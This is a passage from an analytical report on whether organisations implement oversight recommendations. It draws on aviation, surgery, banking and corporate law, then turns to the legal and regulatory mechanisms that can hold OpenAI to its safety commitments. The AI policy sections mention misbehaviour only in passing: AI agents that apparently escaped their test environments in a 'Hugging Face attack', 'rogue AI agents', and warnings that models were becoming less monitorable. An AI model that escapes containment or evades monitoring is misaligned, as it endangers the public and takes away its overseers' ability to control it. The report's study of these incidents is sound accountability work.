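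The 88% rate covers only closed recommendations, so it leaves out those that the recipient is still resisting or has put off. It is not the chance that a new recommendation will succeed, because difficult recommendations tend to stay open longer.

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reported that the NTSB had made 1,396 recommendations to the FAA, the aviation regulator, since 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them because the FAA's response was unacceptable or because a new recommendation replaced them after a later crash. Replacement doesn't mean the FAA refused, and the new recommendation may still lead to action. But it does mean that another aircraft crashed before the first one was carried out, which is what the recommendation was supposed to prevent.

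The speed of response to recommendations can vary a lot, even after a single accident. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The agency finished its investigation in January 2026 and made 50 recommendations. Six months later, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". She was pressing Congress to act and so had reason to put it strongly, but anyone who judged the response in spring 2025 would have formed far too good an impression.

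### Meta's answers to its Oversight Board

Companies rarely let an outside body publicly track how they respond to its recommendations, but Meta lets its Oversight Board do so. The board makes binding decisions about individual posts and also makes policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but may decline.

The board's transparency reports have used one category for changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information, and another for changes Meta says it has made, or work it says it was already doing, without publishing evidence. On the checklist, a recommendation in the first category would get a 4 if the evidence covers everywhere the change should apply. One in the second would get a 3, or an R if Meta was doing the work before the board asked. If a headline figure for "implemented" recommendations combines both categories, it measures how often Meta claims success, which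 will be at least as often as the board can confirm it.

### What AI companies did about their 2023 promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI that the White House had drawn up. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far each company had fulfilled the commitments by the end of 2024.

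They divided the commitments into 30 smaller items and gave each company one point for every item its own published documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company got 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 points, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with four.

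The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in the summary and 23% in the results, but the category ranks low with either figure. The averages differ only because Palantir has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the table.

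These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be more or less than what they did. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets zero, even though most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and silence about security can be sensible. Some companies also got points for very little. The average for marking AI-generated pictures and sound was 92%, partly because half the companies had no models that generate either and got the points automatically. The average among the other eight was 84%. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government consortium.

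The wording of the promises made scoring harder. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for the commitment to "empower" trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations. They also noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse, so a stricter scorer could reasonably have refused the point.

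The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so the head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies may have earned many of their points for things they did before the promise. The study had no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show how much any of the sixteen companies changed because it had signed.

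The scores also cover only the period through the end of 2024, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't reflect the progress report on voluntary commitments it published two months later, or anything it has done since.

### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals but not clearly in Ontario

Surgery is an unusually good setting for testing whether a measure helps once organisations have adopted it, because hospitals in many places have introduced the same measure and deaths are easy to count.

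The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later count the instruments and sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to a district hospital in Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11% to 7%.

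Deaths in the study almost halved after hospitals introduced a simple checklist, and this result persuaded many health systems to require one. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during those months would look like an effect of the checklist. The teams also knew that researchers were watching them. Deaths fell less in the four hospitals in richer countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, and that fall could have been due to chance.

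A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from 2010 made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found a death rate of 0.71% before and 0.65% after. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

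The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance, though the checklist may still have had an effect. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise. If the measured difference was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the operations in the second period. The study does rule out an effect anywhere near as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

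In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial on the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that the Ontario teams hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals had reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still scrubbing and nobody is listening. He also thought three months was too short, because teams need time and training to learn a new way of working.

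Leape may well be right, but his explanation is a better defense of the checklist than of the mandate. If the teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation, then requiring the checklist and publishing compliance figures was not enough to get them to use it. If the chatbot company reported that its doctor had signed 100% of its releases, that figure might be no better evidence of actual review than Ontario's figures were of actual checklist use.

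The dispute is hard to settle with hospital records, because they show that a team completed the form but not how. Even in the eight hospitals, where researchers did observe the teams, staff carried out all six measured safety steps in only about 57% of operations, up from about 34%. So partial use can apparently accompany a large improvement, at least where staff are trying.

### Hospitals that investigate the same accident again

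In hospitals, a root cause analysis is an investigation into why an accident happened, and it is meant to end with measures to prevent another. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from one large academic institution over eight years and found that only 106 included any proposed solutions.

Training was the most common kind of solution, at 20% of the total, and reminders of existing policy made up another 15%. Both are weak measures. Process changes, which vary in strength, made up almost 20%. The same types of accident kept happening during the eight years, even though staff had investigated earlier ones.

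The study covered only one institution, which may have been better or worse than others, and it couldn't show that stronger measures would have prevented the later accidents. It does show that an organisation can finish every investigation, carry out most of what it decides, and keep having the same kinds of accidents.

### Whether stronger oversight goes with better results

None of these studies is about committees. Research on banks comes closer, because banks have long had risk managers and board risk committees and publish a lot about them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored 72 large American bank holding companies on the standing of their risk managers. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee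 was.

During the 2008 financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

This is some of the best evidence that internal oversight helps, and it suggests that outsiders should be able to learn something from comparing the risk officer's pay with that of the head of trading. A risk officer who earns a fraction as much is probably losing arguments. But the banks chose their own arrangements. Cautious directors might appoint a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans, in which case the loans would have been safer whoever held the job. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to allow for this and still found the pattern, but no method can fully correct for a bank's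 unmeasured attitude to risk.

The opposite bias is just as possible. Companies often set up a safety committee because something has gone badly wrong. A simple comparison could show that companies with committees have more accidents, even if every committee reduces them.

Studying a change that organisations didn't choose for themselves avoids this problem. Ontario came close, since almost every hospital in the province adopted a checklist at about the same time, including those that would never have volunteered. The effect there was much smaller than among the eight hospitals in the first study, perhaps partly because organisations that volunteer for a reform are already more willing to make it work. That is a reason to be careful with any study of companies that chose to have strong committees.

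Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied how large American companies responded when investors pressed them to buy back their own shares in the 1980s and early 1990s. A buyback returns spare cash to shareholders, so managers can't spend it on projects of their own. Many companies announced a buyback programme, but some of them then didn't buy the shares. This was more likely where the chief executive had more power over the board, where the company had done something similar before, or where it shared directors with companies that had.

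An unfinished buyback isn't always a broken promise, because these programmes usually allow a company to buy shares without requiring it to, and its finances may change. The study shows which companies tended not to follow through, but it can't prove that a powerful chief executive was the cause. The finding is still worrying for safety reviews, because some companies didn't buy the shares even though any investor could check their accounts, and safety promises are usually much harder to check.

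### Choosing a starting estimate

A starting estimate is the chance that a recommendation will succeed, judged from how similar recommendations have fared elsewhere, before considering what this company has done. Statisticians call it a base rate or a prior. It helps readers avoid giving too much weight to a convincing announcement or a bad impression of the company.

| Figure | What counts as success | Why it may mislead |
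|---|---|---|
| 77% of GAO's recommendations after five years | GAO has evidence that the agency did what it asked, or met the aim in another way | An outsider follows up every year |
| 88% of the NTSB's closures in 2025 | The NTSB found the action acceptable | Recommendations that are still open don't count |
| 53% of the White House items in Wang and colleagues | The company published enough to show that it had met the item | Secrecy counts as failure, and some points were automatic |

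GAO's rate is the most useful of these for the step from recommended to implemented, because it counts everything GAO recommended and allows a fixed time. It is probably too high an estimate for most companies. GAO chooses its own recommendations and publishes most of them, so an agency can't drop one from the list. GAO generally checks on each at least once a year, and in 2025 it wrote to the heads of 31 departments and agencies about the most important ones. Congress, which controls the agencies' money, reads the results. A company that reviews itself usually has none of these safeguards, and it decides when a recommendation is finished.

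Companies might carry out a larger share of recommendations than GAO's rate suggests. An agency may have to wait for a new law or for another agency, while a company's board can order a change and pay for it the same week. An internal committee may also negotiate its recommendations with managers beforehand, which makes them easier to carry out. A company might then exceed GAO's rate honestly, but mostly with weak measures. In the hospital figures on corrective actions, staff completed almost all of the weak ones and about three-quarters of the strong ones, so it makes sense to start with a lower estimate for a strong measure, such as a software block, than for a weak one, such as a training course.

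For a company that publishes little and has no outsider following up, around 50% after four or five years seems a reasonable starting estimate, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The 53% for AI companies is close, but it measures something different, so it doesn't confirm the estimate. The estimate after ninety days should be far lower, since many of GAO's successes took years.

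Readers should update their estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose the chatbot company has adopted ten recommendations and a reader initially expects it to implement about five, a 50% chance for each. Suppose also that companies publish an owner and a completion date for 60% of the measures they go on to implement, but for only 20% of those they don't. Publishing both is then three times as likely for a measure that will be implemented as for one that won't. If the company publishes both for the doctor's signature, the odds that it will implement that measure rise from even to three to one, or from 50% to 75%. If it publishes neither, the chance falls to about 33%. These percentages are invented, but choosing their own makes readers state how much an announcement should change their estimate.

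No comparable figure exists for how often implemented measures prove effective, which is the last step. The surgical studies suggest that a measure is likely to achieve less than the first favorable trial reported, particularly where the people who have to use it didn't ask for it. For this step, the company's own results matter much more than any average. Once the chatbot company has counted dangerous answers in the same way before and after the doctor started work, the starting estimate is no longer needed.

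## Who can hold a company to its promise

When a company reviews itself, no body like GAO or Congress follows up, but shareholders, attorneys general, regulators and employees can each put some pressure on the company. Most of them can act only after something has gone wrong.

### Shareholders who sue the directors

Boeing and OpenAI's for-profit corporation are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. If directors fail in those duties, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. These suits usually follow a disaster that has already cost the company a lot of money.

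The rule on oversight comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court explained that directors can fail in this duty by setting up no reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its reports.

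Shareholders rarely got past the first stage of such a case until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria in an outbreak that killed three people. Tests had been finding the bacteria in its factories for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad results. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers often briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court decided that this did not show the board had made any effort to monitor food safety, which was central to the company's survival, and let the case continue. The parties later settled for $60 million.

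The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Before the first 737 MAX crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. According to the shareholders' complaint, the directors treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let the claim against the directors proceed, and two months later they agreed to a settlement under which insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who do certification work for the FAA.

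Neither case went to trial, so no court found that the directors had broken their duties. Both boards were in trouble mainly because they had no oversight system. In 2022 the same court dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The board had made a committee responsible for cybersecurity, but the committee had not reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. The court considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, so having a committee that barely worked was enough to protect the directors.

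Directors also have strong protection when they make a bad decision. Judges generally don't second-guess a business decision by informed directors who have no conflict of interest, and Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Suppose the chatbot company's directors read the doctor's warning, discuss it for two hours and launch anyway. They would probably be safe from a lawsuit even if people were harmed, unless they had knowingly broken the law. They would be at greater legal risk if they had arranged never to see the doctor's reports.

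The *Caremark* rule therefore gives a board a good reason to set up a safety committee and keep minutes, but a much weaker one to do what the committee recommends. The minutes can also help shareholders, who can ask to inspect certain records before they sue. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases both relied on what the boards' records did and did not contain. Minutes showing that directors heard a clear warning and did nothing would support the second kind of claim.

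Shareholders have less power over OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because it belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general would be the person most likely to sue the nonprofit's directors. Shareholders would also find it hard to sue the corporation's directors for delaying a profitable model on safety grounds, because the corporation's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in such decisions.

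### The terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

The restructuring agreements are unusual because they turn some of a company's promises about its safety committee into commitments to a public authority. Under the California agreement, the state Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The parties are the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, so a member of the public who spots a breach would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

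The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to do what it agreed, and the attorney general has reserved all his rights. His decision not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information, so in theory he could challenge the restructuring if the information was inaccurate. But that would be a drastic response to a late report or an understaffed committee.

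His powers to get information are more practical. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give him the unpublished contract that sets out the SSC's right of approval, and warn him before any material change to the SSC's authority. For larger events, such as a change in who controls the corporation, he gets at least 21 days' notice and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The clause on experts doesn't cover safety failures, so he could not use it to make the nonprofit pay for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

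Some terms would be much easier to enforce than others. Anyone could check OpenAI's promise to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI kept it when Paul Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

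The SSC's right of approval is harder to define. The memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so a judge might first have to establish what the committee did before October 2025. The nonprofit could also enforce the right itself, because its contract is with the corporation. But nine of its directors would have to decide whether to act against a company they also run.

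The same overlap affects the committee's staffing. The memorandum requires the corporation to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The directors could therefore give the SSC its own staff without asking either attorney general, if they thought it needed one. The *Report Card* misstates this term as a requirement that the nonprofit staff the SSC properly.

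Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the corporation had not yet published its first annual report on progress towards its mission. The first anniversary of the restructuring came at the end of October, and the report does not appear to have come out by early December. The memorandum sets no exact due date for the first report, so OpenAI may argue that it is not late. It also doesn't specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could meet the requirement with one that describes grants and new products at length and the SSC in a paragraph.

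### California goes to court

After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September 2026 rather than relying on the memorandum. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The inquiry covers cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

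A subpoena can demand documents, but a company may dispute how much it has to hand over. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than seven weeks after announcing its subpoena. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleged that OpenAI had responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

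The suit relies on older law. It invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger a community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts that argument, a company could break the law by not following its stated process, even if no AI statute required that process.

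The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reported. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of eighty escapes counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. If the court instead counted misleading statements to a million customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each entity. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

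The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the SSC, is one of the two named defendants. The state can therefore seek the committee's records as evidence, and these might show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. But the case could settle first, leaving the records private.

### Laws that make a published framework binding

California's SB 53 is the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses most of the details, but breaking a promise in the framework violates state law. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days, which gives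 readers a dated version to compare against.

| Law | Who enforces it | What it can demand | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A published framework, compliance with it, and reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
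| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Documents, access to test a model, measures to reduce risk, or withdrawal of the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement from August 2026 |

The EU can impose much larger fines. For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while one violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. An evaluation could show whether a safeguard exists and whether it works. But by December 2026 the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

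Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. An audit could raise a measure on the checklist from 3 to 4. Whether it does will depend largely on who chooses the auditor and how much of the report the public sees.

SB 53's first public test came when the watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it over GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. But the watchdog could do no more than publish its complaint, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. No fine has become public. The framework in that dispute is also open to interpretation, which makes it harder to enforce.

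The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that, which may be why California brought its case under older, broader laws.

### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking its safety framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove promises from the framework. A company with an ambitious framework could then face more legal risk than a competitor that promised very little.

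OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, may be an example. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. These are the main differences the group found:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No matching commitment |
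| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards are sufficient | No matching responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly covers models released to outsiders |

OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 if it doesn't follow the newer document, so Not For Private Gain doubts the company's commitment to anything that appears only in the older one. The last difference is particularly serious because the Hugging Face attack began in internal testing.

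OpenAI wrote the new framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and kept the Preparedness Framework in effect. A company can reasonably write one document for regulators and a more demanding one for its staff, so the narrower document is not evidence that the staff now do less. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, which suggests that at least one commitment missing from the new framework still influenced what the company did.

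The comparison covers only OpenAI and comes from a group that campaigned against the restructuring. It shows that OpenAI put fewer commitments in the document that carries penalties, but not that SB 53 caused OpenAI to abandon any it would otherwise have kept.

Lawmakers can limit the problem by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects. SB 53 does this for several subjects, including how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models and how it uses outside assessors, though a company can still write "may" instead of "will". Breaking a promise can also still be legally risky after a company drops it from its framework. In its lawsuit, California treats OpenAI's other public statements about safety as promises to its customers, and a judge may agree.

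For the checklist, a reader should use the strongest version of a promise the company has published and note which document it comes from.

### The Federal Trade Commission asks for documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. In September 2026 an official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. On 14 October the agency served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, according to the *Report Card*. It asked for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

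The FTC can issue a demand without accusing the company of anything, and it may find nothing to pursue. Even if it does find something, it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often negotiates an order setting out what the company must do, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order.

A regulator can make a company set up an independent committee, but this can take years. In 2012, Facebook accepted an FTC order over claims that it had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order and to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also had to certify regularly that the company was complying. The committee was much better protected than one a company sets up voluntarily, because abolishing it would have broken a legal order.

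### The White House accord has no penalty

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with similar provisions for an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking it. For enforcement, the administration relies mainly on publicity and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

In early December, the accord had no record of compliance to judge because its first deadline, 31 December, had not passed. The embedded assessments at OpenAI, which the company has linked to the accord, are not the audit the accord calls for.

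The accord could still have legal effects that it does not mention. If a company falsely announces that it has complied, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. Once an auditor has reported a serious problem to the board committee, the directors can no longer claim that they never heard of it. Shareholders bringing a *Caremark* case would look for that report first.

### Employees can show what the company left out

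Employees often know that a company has broken a promise long before a regulator does, but they risk their jobs if they report it. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or is breaking the law. They can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and can sue if the company retaliates. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons.

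Large developers must also have an anonymous channel for these reports and share them with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help a safety committee whose members otherwise depend on management for information.

The law doesn't generally protect employees who take their concerns to an outside research group. That limit matters in a dispute at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers at about the start of October 2026. On 8 October they published a letter to the SSC, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to do three things:

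- Keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors.
- Keep its most advanced models monitorable, so that people can follow their reasoning and catch misbehaviour.
- Reaffirm its open culture, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, as saying that OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor its models. Mikita Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to prevent that loss, and says senior people at OpenAI knew and approved of the work. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive message because the IT department had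 failed to remove her access to an executive's email, and that she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the press.

OpenAI replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company agreed that keeping models monitorable needs an industry-wide commitment, and said it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors.

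Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the investigation and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. A company does need rules about confidential information, particularly while it investigates a security breach. But if the rules were still changing during that investigation, as the letter claims, staff may not have known what the rules allowed. Dated copies of the written policies in force in July and August would help settle this.

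The SSC does not appear to have responded publicly. Research leaders replied instead, and they are part of the management that the committee oversees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang said that OpenAI's leadership claimed to strongly agree with the letter. The committee may have looked into the matter privately. If it did, even a short public statement of what it examined would have shown the remaining staff that they could bring it a concern and get an answer.

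OpenAI went ahead with the assessors in November, including METR. The letter probably didn't cause this, because Altman had already made the promise in September and OpenAI said the contracts were nearly finished. On the checklist, the first request would get an R. The second stays at 1, because OpenAI accepted the aim without setting a date or a measure. The third would need a published policy that tells employees whom they may talk to and about what.

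Twenty House Democrats responded to the firings by writing to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A letter from individual members can't compel an answer, but a congressional committee with subpoena power could demand the records of the firings and question the SSC's members under oath.

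### How far each mechanism reaches

In the table, "compel" means the mechanism can lead to an order, a penalty or a binding settlement about that stage. "Expose" means it can reveal evidence but can't force a change. The entries describe legal powers, and nobody has yet used several of them against an AI company. None of the mechanisms can readily force a company to accept a recommendation its board has rejected, though several could reveal the rejection.

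| Mechanism | Promised | Recommended | Adopted | Implemented | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder lawsuit | – | Expose | Compel | Expose | – |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Compel | – | Compel | Compel | – |
| California's lawsuit | Compel | Expose | Compel | Compel | Compel |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Compel | – | Compel | Compel | Expose |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | – | – | Expose | Expose | – |
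| EU AI Act | Compel | – | Compel | Compel | Compel |
| Federal Trade Commission | Compel | Expose | Compel | Compel | Expose |
| White House accord | – | – | Expose | Expose | – |
| Employees | Expose | Expose | Expose | Expose | Expose |
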